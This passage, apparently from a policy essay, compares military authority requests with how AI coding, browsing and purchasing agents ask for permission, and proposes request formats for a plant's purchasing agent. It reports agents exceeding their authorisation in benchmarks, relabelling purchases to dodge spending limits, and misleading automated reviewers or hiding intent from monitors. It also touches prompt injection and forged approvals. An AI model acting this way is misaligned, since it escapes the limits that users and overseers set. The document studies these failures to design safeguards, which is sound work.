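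The administration has given only a partial answer. President Trump accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might "possibly" explain the strike, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. If so, some began before Hegseth took office. Hegseth still defended the war as "courageous and historic" in November, while members of Congress were trying to impeach him (Stewart, 2026, *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war*).

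The investigating officer reportedly gave Central Command a first version of the findings in April. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In October, Common Dreams, an outlet strongly critical of the war, reported in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections.

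Secrecy may have affected the military's own commanders too. Cohen reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews all the relevant intelligence after a major strike, but that as of early July nobody had ordered a review of Minab. The US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. CNN's sources disagreed, saying the two could have run at the same time. They also said Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned from interviews, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

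## How AI agents ask for permission today, and how people answer

An AI agent that needs more authority usually has to ask its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. A busy user may answer dozens or hundreds of these requests a day. Most of the evidence about them comes from coding agents, which write and run software. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through the company's public interface.

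### Settings and lists

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can settle many questions before it starts work by writing allow rules for actions it may take without asking, ask rules for actions that always need approval, and deny rules for actions it may not take. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and stops at the first match. If a company denies every command for a cloud service, a developer's rule allowing one harmless command has no effect, much as a commander can't widen a superior's rules.

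The software enforces these rules and doesn't rely on the language model to follow them. A user who writes "don't delete anything" in the instructions influences what the model tries to do, but doesn't add a rule.

Users also choose a permission mode, which covers everything the rules leave open. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six:

| Mode | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Manual | Asks before most file edits, commands and network access |
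| Accept edits | Edits files in the working folder without asking, and asks about most other things |
| Plan | Researches and proposes changes, but normally edits nothing until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | Sends riskier actions to an automated reviewer |
| Don't ask | Refuses almost anything that would need a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Skips nearly all checks |

"Don't ask" is a restrictive default like the *Sanremo Handbook*'s, and "bypass permissions" is a very permissive one.

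Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, does most of its work in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must ask for permission. OpenAI's own settings, described in *Running Codex safely*, let Codex reach expected internet addresses, block forbidden ones, and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

### A coding agent's request

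Suppose Claude Code, in manual mode, has changed some code and wants to run the project's tests. The software finds no rule that covers the command, so it pauses and shows the user the command, a short description ("Run the test suite") and four possible answers:

- Yes, which allows the command once.
- Yes, and don't ask again about this kind of command.
- Yes, and switch to auto mode.
- No.

If the user chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule that also applies to later sessions on the same project. A similar approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends. Anthropic offers these broader approvals only when the prompt can show everything they would allow.

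The user can add a comment when answering yes or no. If the user refuses with a comment, Claude takes the comment as the reason and continues working, but it normally stops if there is no comment.

The prompt is much shorter than a military request. It doesn't include the consequences of refusal, and the user has to work out from the command what might go wrong. That is easy when the command runs a test suite, but not when it is long or starts a script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and links 31 of them to prompts that gave the user too little information. Automatic approval contributed to 80. Because every report involves harm, they can't show how often a prompt or an automatic approval leads to it.

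### Automated reviewers

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and has since made it the usual starting mode for interactive use of Claude Code. The software still applies the user's rules first, except for allow rules broad enough to let almost any command skip review. Claude may read files and edit most of those in its working folder. Most other actions go to a second AI model, which approves or blocks them.

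If Claude tries to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project's code, the reviewer blocks it by default and gives Claude the reason. The user can clear the block with a message that names the action and the branch of the project it would affect. "You can force-push" isn't specific enough because it doesn't name the branch. An approval covers only one action unless the user makes it a standing one. A company can reduce the number of these exchanges by telling the reviewer in advance which code repositories and internet domains it trusts, as Anthropic recommends for routine internal work.

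The reviewer sees only the user's messages and Claude's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the software removes Claude's own explanations so that Claude can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions.

A military approval authority, by contrast, depends on the commander's justification. Anthropic's reviewer can work without a justification because the user's messages usually show what the user wanted, and it did worse when engineers tried including the explanations and file contents. But leaving these out also removes some useful information. If the user never mentioned a particular job on a shared computer, the reviewer can't tell whether Claude looked up the job's number or made it up.

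In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff sessions. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user authorised, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier.

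If the reviewer returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action, so silence doesn't count as consent here either. Restrictions that a user states in conversation are less secure. If a user says "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer enforces this until the user lifts it, even if Claude judges that the condition has been met. But the reviewer finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code shortens long conversations. The restriction is lost if the shortened version leaves out that message. The Sanremo message format avoids this problem by repeating every rule in force. Anthropic advises users to write a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

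Codex has a similar reviewer, although OpenAI still sends approval prompts to the user by default. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

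According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a Codex user can override a refusal, but the reviewer can refuse again if its policy rules out that kind of action. An employer can write part of the policy, and the employer's version takes precedence over the user's. An employee using Codex at work is therefore more like a commander in the middle of the chain of command than one at the top.

Trębacz and colleagues caution that their reviewer doesn't guarantee security. In their tests, people and software sometimes misled it into approving commands. They also don't expect it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless.

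### An agent that browses and buys

Browser agents tend to have less developed procedures. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that they gave users few chances to intervene during a task. Two, Perplexity's Comet and an agent from Browser Use, gave none once the user had set the task. Five of the 30 agents, including ChatGPT's, had a "watch mode" that let users follow critical actions as they happened. Developers update these products often, so some of this may have changed.

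Claude can also work in the Chrome browser and use ordering tools that shops provide. Suppose a user in auto mode asks it to buy printer paper and gives a shop's web address. Under Anthropic's published rules, the request would go like this:

1. Claude opens the shop's page without asking, because the user named it.
2. If a step could send the page's contents or the user's login details to a different site, the reviewer blocks it by default.
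3. Claude calls the shop's ordering tool. If the tool's developer has marked it as needing the user's interaction, the software shows the user a prompt, even if an allow rule covers the tool. The automated reviewer has no part in this decision.
4. The order goes through only if the user approves it. In "don't ask" mode the software expects nobody to answer, so it refuses the order.

This protection depends on the shop's developer marking the tool. If Claude clicks the "buy" button on a web page, there is no tool to mark. Anthropic's list of actions that the reviewer blocks by default is mostly about software work and doesn't mention purchases, so the reviewer would apparently have to judge whether the purchase went beyond what the user asked for.

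### Asking an online service for one more permission

When an agent uses someone's online account, the service that runs the account also limits what it can do. Many services use OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. The app receives a token, a digital pass that carries certain permissions, which the standard calls scopes. It can start with very few scopes and ask for another when it needs one:

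1. An agent whose token only lets it read a calendar tries to add a meeting.
2. The service refuses because the token's scope is insufficient, and can name the missing scope.
3. The agent's software sends the user to a page that asks for consent to that scope.
4. If the user agrees, the software gets a new token and the agent tries again.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects many agents to outside tools, can use the same procedure.

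A request for an OAuth scope resembles a commander's request for a single supplemental measure, but scopes are often broad. For example, a scope for making payments may not limit the amount. An extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests lets software add details such as the amount and the recipient, so a user can approve one payment of 40 euros to a particular shop.

A service may also be unable to tell from an ordinary token whether a person or an agent is using the account. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes adding credentials that identify the agent, the person it acts for and the limits on what it may do. It also proposes using software to translate users' plain-language permissions into rules that a computer can enforce and an auditor can check. A service could then verify that someone had delegated the authority, but not that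 they had understood what they were delegating.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) proposes ConLeash, an authorisation system for MCP, to address the problem of consent. Its user study compared the system with a baseline but had only 16 participants, too few to show how users would treat ConLeash's requests after months of daily work.

### How carefully people read prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and points out that they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. But the approval rate is weak evidence on its own, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 percent if only 3 percent of requests were bad. High approval rates also occur without boredom, since OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about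 99 percent of the requests it sees.

Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is much better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that testers had approved. It let through only six that testers refused.

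The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage than developers who were. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. Neither point explains why the testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17 percent early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, even though they had just as little at stake at the start. In the test for choosing between approval and delegation, the chance that a review catches a bad action would be about 0.14 for these testers and 0.89 for the software.

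Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. This is worrying because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems were more likely to approve actions this way. This may be because heavy users both hear about more problems and face more prompts, but a survey can't establish that.

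*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared people's earlier and later reviews of code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and reviewers put less effort into their comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Better agents could explain some of the rise, but the rise remained after the researchers controlled for the calendar date. The study concerns finished code, so it is only indirect evidence about permission prompts.

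Writing rules in advance isn't necessarily safer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) summarises an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some were asked to approve each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote policies beforehand. The policies stopped less overreach than either of the other methods. But the people who were asked about each action also did poorly, explicitly approving most of the overreaching ones.

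Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners were generally comfortable granting limited, low-risk access, but more reluctant about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. The researchers warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of a stable preference, because a user may just be tired of the prompts.

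### What changes with experience

People hand over more decisions as they get used to an agent. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. (A turn is the work Claude does between one user message and the next stop.)

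Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. That conclusion is plausible, but this way of supervising, like Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, doesn't suit actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that such actions made up only 0.8 percent of those in a separate sample, but a single one can do a lot of damage.

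The comparison is also limited by its sample, which includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone in it who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had therefore averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusually willing to trust the agent from the start, and they may have had harder tasks, which need more correction.

By the summer, many users had turned off most of the permission prompts. In Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions, and about half of the active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for commands. Some of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff. A company that compares automated review only with careful manual approval therefore leaves out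 the many users who approve everything in advance.

### How often agents stop to ask

Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A minority of these stops were requests for authority. Claude was offering a choice between approaches in 35 percent of them, asking for missing credentials or access in 12 percent, and asking for approval before an action in 11 percent.

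By contrast, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share, found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns. Users interrupted it in roughly 4 to 5 percent of turns, and they objected to or corrected its work after nearly half of their prompts.

The two groups of users differ, because Baumann and colleagues studied early adopters working on public projects. The researchers may also have counted stops differently. Anthropic has the larger sample, but outsiders can check the *SWE-chat* data. Neither study shows how often Claude should have asked and didn't. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but auto mode may reduce the number of questions because it encourages Claude to keep working without asking for clarification.

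### After a refusal

When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives an instruction to treat the limit in good faith. It may look for a safer way to do the task, but it may not try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to answer prompts again. If Claude is running with nobody to ask, it skips the blocked action and carries on with the rest of its work.

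OpenAI's system also gives Codex a reason for each refusal and stops it after repeated refusals. Trębacz and colleagues say they keep the reviewer separate from the agent doing the work because developers optimise that agent to finish tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, released in September 2026, is stricter. It requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at the time of release, so the draft describes how the company wants its models to behave rather than how they do.

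An agent that follows any of these instructions still has to work out what a refusal covers. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject a single action without rejecting the whole approach, and the reverse. Suppose a user refuses to let an agent install a software library. The agent can reasonably look for another library if the user dislikes that one's licence, but if the user wants no new libraries, installing a different one would defeat the purpose of the refusal, just as asking an ally to bomb a forbidden area would. The agent can't tell from a bare "no" which the user meant, so Claude Code has good reason to stop when a user refuses without comment.

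## Designing authority requests for AI agents

Claude Code's permission prompt doesn't include the consequences of refusing, and a bare "no" leaves the scope of the refusal unclear. The military format has room for both, so it is a reasonable starting point for AI agents' requests.

In this invented example, a bottling plant has an AI agent that buys spare parts and may spend up to $5,000 per purchase. A gearbox on one of the filling lines is wearing out. At 14:00 the agent finds a new one for $6,200, on offer until 17:00. Only the plant manager can approve the extra $1,200. The table shows roughly what the plant could borrow from the military procedure and what it would have to change.

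| Step | Borrowed | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Look for existing authority first | Payment software enforces the limit |
| Writing | Five paragraphs, with the consequences of refusal | Trusted software supplies the facts it can check |
| Deciding | Full, limited or refused; silence grants nothing | Caps on how many requests reach the manager |
| Passing the answer down | Full text and a serial number | A signed grant goes to the payment software |
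| Acting without asking | A few actions need no request | A short list replaces self-defence |
| Using a chain | Middle levels may refuse or narrow | The manager automatically hears when they do |

### Noticing the limit

A $5,000 limit needs no interpretation, and models handle such rules well. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested three models on cases in which a written policy settled whether to act or ask. Each scored at least 97 percent, and all six errors were unnecessary questions.

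Models are less reliable when nobody has written the rule down. Pochampally also had ten models judge proposed actions and then carry out the same tasks with tools. All ten asked the user less often when they carried out the tasks, and one model's rate of asking fell from 47.5 percent of cases to 4.2 percent. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. The test environment did not block overstepping, and the agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2 percent of runs. In matched tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent), such as a sale ending at 17:00, than when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6 percent). Setting the models to reason for longer made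 almost no difference overall.

The plant therefore shouldn't rely on the agent to stop itself. The payment software should decline any payment over $5,000 and open a request. This is an advantage over the military case, because a submarine's torpedo tubes have no mechanism that checks a launch against the rules of engagement.

The agent still has to recognise cases that the software can't, such as a $4,000 service contract that might count as a spare part. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that an agent act when it is clearly within its authority, ask at the boundary, and escalate or abstain beyond it. The agent should have to be surer before taking more serious actions. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) weighs the harm an error would do against the time a person would spend on the decision. It finds that overconfident models escalate too few decisions and underconfident models too many.

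Training may help agents learn when to ask for authority. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that agents need and checks whether they ask for it. Agents had pass rates of 75 to 89 percent with complete information, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide whether to ask. A model then trained with a score that rewarded useful questions and penalised needless ones improved in both its questions and its work. The benchmark covers missing facts rather than missing permission, so the gain may not carry over to authority requests. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes the company's use of a related method, which puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming.

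### The request under five headings

Here is what the purchasing agent could send:

> Purchase authority request, serial 14, sent at 14:10
>
> 1. Background and justification. The gearbox on filling line 2 is wearing out and the plant has no spare (maintenance report, this morning). Hale Drives is selling a new one for $6,200, including tax and delivery tomorrow (quote attached). The agent's limit is $5,000 per purchase. If the manager refuses, the best alternative would arrive ten days later than the new gearbox. Maintenance estimates a 30 percent chance that the old gearbox will fail in those ten days. A failure would stop the line for about five days on average and cost $3,000 a day (production office).
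> 2. New authority requested. The agent asks to buy the quoted gearbox from Hale Drives for at most $6,200 in total, before 17:00 today.
> 3. Existing authority to cancel. None.
> 4. Existing authority that stays in force. The agent may spend up to $5,000 per purchase and $20,000 per month, from approved suppliers only, with no non-refundable deposits. It has $8,300 left this month and would have $2,100 left after this purchase.
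> 5. Additional remarks. The agent needs an answer by 16:45. Within its current limits, it can ask Hale Drives to extend the offer or order a reconditioned gearbox for $4,600, which would arrive in 11 days, with free cancellation for the first three days. If nobody answers, it will ask for the extension, order the reconditioned gearbox if Hale Drives says no, and report what it did.

The headings come almost unchanged from the format Cole and colleagues recommend. The main addition is the list of options in paragraph 5. A manager who sees only the $6,200 offer may think the only choices are to accept it or let the line stop.

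With the options and consequences side by side, the manager can compare their costs. Refusing saves $1,600, the price difference between the two gearboxes, but adds an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 × $3,000, or $4,500, so the new gearbox looks like the better buy. If the chance of failure were 10 percent instead of 30, the expected loss would be only $1,500 and the reconditioned gearbox would be slightly better. The decision depends mostly on maintenance's estimate of that chance, and the manager can phone them to discuss it.

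Paragraph 4 is useful here too. The purchase would leave only $2,100 for the rest of the month, which the justification doesn't mention.

No published experiment tests whether people make better decisions with this format than with an ordinary permission prompt. Stating the consequences of refusal, a practice taken from the military, is plausibly useful, but it could backfire by giving the agent a chance to alarm the manager.

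### An agent that argues its own case

A commander's staff may object to an exaggerated request, but the purchasing agent writes its requests alone. It can write a fluent case for almost any purchase, and it may know the gearbox market much better than the manager does.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) discusses what aviation researchers call an authority gradient, in which a large gap in experience or authority keeps people from speaking up. The paper warns that an agent may be reluctant to challenge a request. It also seems possible that a manager would be reluctant to refuse a request from an agent that appears to know more.

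The designers of Claude Code's automated reviewer avoid this problem by hiding the agent's explanations from it. That wouldn't work well here, because without them the manager may not know that the gearbox is wearing out. It would be better to separate the facts from the argument. Trusted software, which the agent cannot alter, would copy the price from the quote, the limits from the payment system and the failure estimate from the maintenance report. The agent's reasoning would follow in a clearly labeled box.

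In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) had 15 language models decide whether to approve a compromised agent's actions. The models caught 30 percent of the attacks when the agent described the action and 98 percent when trusted software described it. They also refused 16 percent of the harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials.

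This is good evidence that an agent's description can hide what the agent is about to do, but weaker evidence about managers, because the experiments had no human participants. It also doesn't address exaggeration that looks honest. Trusted software can confirm that maintenance wrote "30 percent" but not that the number is right.

The threat of a court martial probably keeps many officers' requests honest, but a software agent has no career or liberty to lose. The company can replace the agent or narrow its authority, and its developer can retrain it, but it is unclear whether these prospects would influence its next request. The plant therefore has to check more beforehand and name a person responsible for the agent's purchases.

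One easy way to check whether requests exaggerate risk is to count the breakdowns that follow refusals. If the manager refuses 20 requests, each with a predicted 30 percent chance of a breakdown, about six breakdowns should follow. If only one does, the agent or the maintenance office is probably exaggerating. This method is untested for agents. It needs a fair number of refusals, and it works only if the manager doesn't mostly refuse requests that already look exaggerated.

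### Granting, refusing and not answering

Suppose the manager agrees at 15:20:

> This is approval serial 9, in answer to request serial 14. The purchasing agent may buy one gearbox from Hale Drives, as quoted, for at most $6,200 including tax and delivery. This approval covers one payment, expires at 17:00 today, and applies to no other agent. The limits in paragraph 4 of the request still apply to everything else.

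This is the limited grant from the military procedure, with tighter limits than most commanders would want. Kodathala and colleagues describe a similar rule in European payment regulations. The code that approves a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, so that changing either makes the code invalid. If Hale Drives adds $40 for packing at the checkout, the payment software should decline the charge, and the agent has to ask again. A manager who wants to avoid a second request can approve $6,300 instead.

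The full text also protects the plant from a vague "yes". Pochampally replied to agents' questions with a fixed approval. Agents then went ahead 97.5 percent of the time when they had asked a simple permission question, 65 percent when they had offered an alternative, and 33 percent when they had asked about timing. The lower rates are probably due to ambiguity rather than disobedience, because "yes" doesn't answer "now or tomorrow?" The gearbox request mentions two other options, so the manager's screen should have a separate button for each one.

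Now suppose the manager says no:

> This refusal, serial 9, answers request serial 14. Do not spend more than $5,000 on a gearbox for line 2 from any supplier. The plant will replace the whole line next month. The reconditioned gearbox is fine. Ask again only if the old one fails.

The manager knows about the replacement and the agent doesn't, just as the superior in the Sanremo sample knew about the diplomacy. The words "from any supplier" keep the agent from finding another seller at $6,100 and asking again. The last sentence gives the agent a condition for asking again, which the Sanremo refusal lacks.

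The agent might still try to relabel the purchase, for instance by having Hale Drives send two invoices for $3,100 each. The payment software should add together payments to one supplier for one item, because an agent that decides what counts as a purchase can easily avoid a limit per purchase.

In the third case, the manager is on a flight and 16:45 passes without an answer. The military rule applies unchanged, so the agent still has only its old authority. It asks Hale Drives for an extension. If the company refuses, the agent orders the reconditioned gearbox, which it could have bought without asking. The manager then has three days to cancel that order.

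*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tests agents in much the same position, where the task is urgent, delay is harmful and the responsible person can't be reached. It counts a run as unsafe if the agent treats silence or a pending request as consent. It attributes 26 of the 32 failures in this category to weak reasoning about authority and only four to pressure from an attacker.

A designer can remove the temptation by taking the decision away from the agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes software that suspends an action that needs higher approval and resumes it only when the answer arrives. The plant should suspend only the purchase and let the agent continue its other work. It should also name a deputy to approve requests when the manager is away, since the Ganjgal battalion shows the harm that can follow when the people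 left in charge can't or won't decide.

### Approvals that someone has forged

At 16:20 an email arrives, apparently from the manager, with the words "go ahead with the gearbox". It could be genuine, or a salesperson could have written it. Armed forces deal with this risk through controlled networks and codes, but a purchasing agent spends its day reading messages from strangers who want to sell to the plant.

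Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should treat instructions inside emails and other documents as information rather than commands, and be more cautious about unverified messages that loosen a limit than about ones that tighten it. The plant could take the same approach. If an unverified email tells the agent to stop buying from Hale Drives, the agent can stop first and check afterwards. A rival supplier could forge such an email to delay the sale, so the agent should report every such stop to the manager.

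In the safest design, the approval bypasses the agent. The manager signs in to the payment system and raises the limit there for this one purchase. If a forged email fools the agent, the payment will still fail.

If grants have to travel as messages, each should carry a digital signature that covers the amount, the seller and the expiry time. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) reports tests of a similar insurance system. It rejected all 100 messages with a false sender, all 100 that reused an old authorisation, and five with altered details such as the amount or the beneficiary. These results are encouraging, but the designers had prepared for these attacks, so the tests don't show how the system would handle a new kind.

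A signature proves who sent a message, but the software must separately check whether that person may grant the request. A signature on Admiral Woodward's attack order in 1982 would have been genuine, but he had no authority to give the order.

Signed grants may also be better evidence in a dispute. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal infrastructure for agents, an approval in a chat service such as Slack has uncertain legal effect and is weaker evidence than a formal legal instrument.

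### Emergency powers without self-defence

A commander's right of self-defence makes sense because people may die while waiting for permission, but designers should not give agents an equivalent right. If an agent could treat any threat to its mission as hostile intent, as US forces can, it might treat an employee who tries to switch it off as hostile. Anthropic instead wants Claude to comply with a genuine request from the company to pause or stop, and to state any disagreement, on the grounds that doing nothing is rarely harmful.

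Agents do meet emergencies, though. Suppose the purchasing agent discovers that a typing error has made it order 40 gearboxes instead of 4, or that a supplier's bank details changed an hour before a large payment. It shouldn't have to wait for a manager before it does anything. Its emergency powers could be a short list:

- Pause its own orders and payments.
- Undo its own recent actions, if doing so restores the previous state and costs less than a fixed amount.
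- Notify the manager, the deputy and the finance office.

Each power needs a limit. Pausing could leave the staff without money for the weekend if the agent also pays wages, so the list should exclude certain payments or require a person to confirm the pause within a few hours. Undoing needs a limit too, because an agent that cancels an order for a scarce part may permanently lose its place in the queue.

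*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that defend computer networks. They may act quickly to contain a threat temporarily, but an operator must confirm any lasting policy change. The distinction is sensible, though a temporary measure can become permanent if nobody is responsible for ending it.

The list excludes all purchases. An agent with emergency spending powers would have a reason to call a worn gearbox an emergency, much as strike cells had a reason to call attacks self-defence. To allow quick spending in real emergencies, such as hiring a pump during a flood, the manager should delegate that authority in advance with its own limit. The agent should report every use of an emergency power at once, and someone should compare the reports with what happened. This list is a proposal, and no study has tested it or one like it on a purchasing agent.

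### Requests through a chain of agents

Larger companies may put one agent in charge of others. Suppose the manager gives an operations agent authority over the plant's supplies, and the operations agent sets the purchasing agent's $5,000 limit. The gearbox request would then go to the operations agent first.

If the operations agent may spend up to $10,000 per purchase, and the manager has allowed it to delegate that authority, it can grant the request. If its own limit is also $5,000, it can refuse, narrow or forward the request, but, like a military headquarters, it can't grant authority it doesn't have.

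*Law at the Speed of AI* describes a common-law rule of agency that an agent may not delegate its authority without the principal's express or implied permission, except for purely routine acts. Under this rule, an operations agent with a $10,000 limit doesn't automatically have the right to delegate that authority.

In several recent designs, software enforces the narrowing. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), an agent can give a sub-agent only purposes, operations and destinations that it already has. If the agent tries to add an outside destination for confidential data, the software rejects the grant before the sub-agent can use it. *Mandato* (2026) adds that an action which needs a person's confirmation at one level can't become automatic at a lower level. It also treats the whole chain of grants as the authority, so a valid final grant isn't enough on its own.

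Requests are harder to judge when an agent says that someone else has approved them. In an example from Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, one agent asks another to refund $120 and says that Alice, a person, approved refunds of up to $200 on the order. The second agent has no evidence of this beyond the first agent's claim. Ghosh's system requires the request to include a record of Alice's approval, with the amount and an expiry time, from a log that the requesting agent can't write to. Later grants in the chain can only narrow that approval.

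Ghosh tested the system on 926 messages, of which 712 were false in some way. The system accepted 10 of the false ones, while an ordinary protocol for messages between agents accepted all 712. All ten errors involved stale evidence, meaning a record of something that was later undone. In the plant, this would be like an approval the manager gave at 15:20 and withdrew at 15:40. The payment software should therefore check that a grant is still in force at the moment of purchase. The system also depends on a signing service that the agents can't control, and would fail if someone took over that service.

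Even with perfect signatures, the operations agent, like a military headquarters, can stop a good request from reaching the manager. Software can easily report every refusal, but the filter would be pointless if each one interrupted the manager. One solution is a daily list of refused requests with reasons, plus an immediate notice when the claimed consequences exceed a set amount, say $2,000, as they would for the gearbox request. If the operations agent lowers the purchasing agent's limit to $3,000, the list should include that too. As far as the published research shows, nobody has tested how well managers use such lists.

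The operations agent should forward the original request along with any comments, rather than its own summary. A summary might omit the reconditioned gearbox or turn "30 percent chance" into "likely". *Accountable partial understanding* similarly requires a chain of authority to lead back to a person in a form that person can interpret.

Tomašev and colleagues point to another weakness of long chains: because each agent carries out any instruction that isn't plainly forbidden, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass through every level unquestioned. They want agents to stop and question ambiguous requests, but they have not tested their framework. If both agents in the plant run on the same model, the second will probably make many of the same mistakes as the first, which makes it a weaker check than a second officer would be.

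### Whether commerce needs a military model

Critics can fairly ask why a company's purchasing agent should follow rules written for warships. Most companies already have spending limits and approval forms, and a purchase may need consent from both a manager and a finance office, neither of which outranks the other. The seller can also try to influence the decision. Hale Drives may have invented the 17:00 deadline to rush the plant, and if Hale has extended such offers past their deadlines before, the agent should mention that in its request.

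The law of agency is a better guide to some of these questions. It developed for people who buy and sell on behalf of others, and Zhang and colleagues base their benchmark on it. It also covers a problem with no close military counterpart. In many legal systems, a company may have to honour a purchase that its agent had no authority to make, if the company led the seller to believe the agent had that authority. A plant should therefore tell its suppliers about a $5,000 limit it relies on.

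But agency law mostly settles who is responsible after a dispute. It doesn't give an agent a way to ask for more authority at 14:10 and get a usable answer by 16:45. The military procedure does, and its useful parts (a complete list of current limits, the consequences of refusing, a numbered reply) don't depend on military rank or organization. They may even work better in commerce, because the plant can put a dollar figure on most of the consequences, while a headquarters has to weigh civilian deaths against letting an enemy escape.

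The objection is strongest for small firms. An owner with one agent and three requests a month needs only a text message giving the price, the reason and the alternative. No trial has compared a military-style request with an ordinary purchase form, so a company that likes its current form has little reason to replace it. It could add a field for the consequences of refusal and see whether that helps.

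### Hard limits and later review

Some security researchers prefer limits that software enforces without exception. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, finds that commercial agents tend to offer only two choices, constant permission requests or an AI reviewer that the user can't always control. It calls for firm enforcement that users can set up easily, and finds that few systems combine firm enforcement, easy setup and precisely written rules.

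A request procedure without hard limits cannot be relied on to keep an agent within its authority. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, which had no such limits, agents still overstepped in 14.0 percent of the runs in which they consulted the principal before finishing, compared with 21.6 percent of the other runs. Asking may not have caused the difference, since agents that ask may be more careful anyway. The tests also used a simulated principal that answered whenever an agent asked and was instructed to refuse unauthorised proposals.

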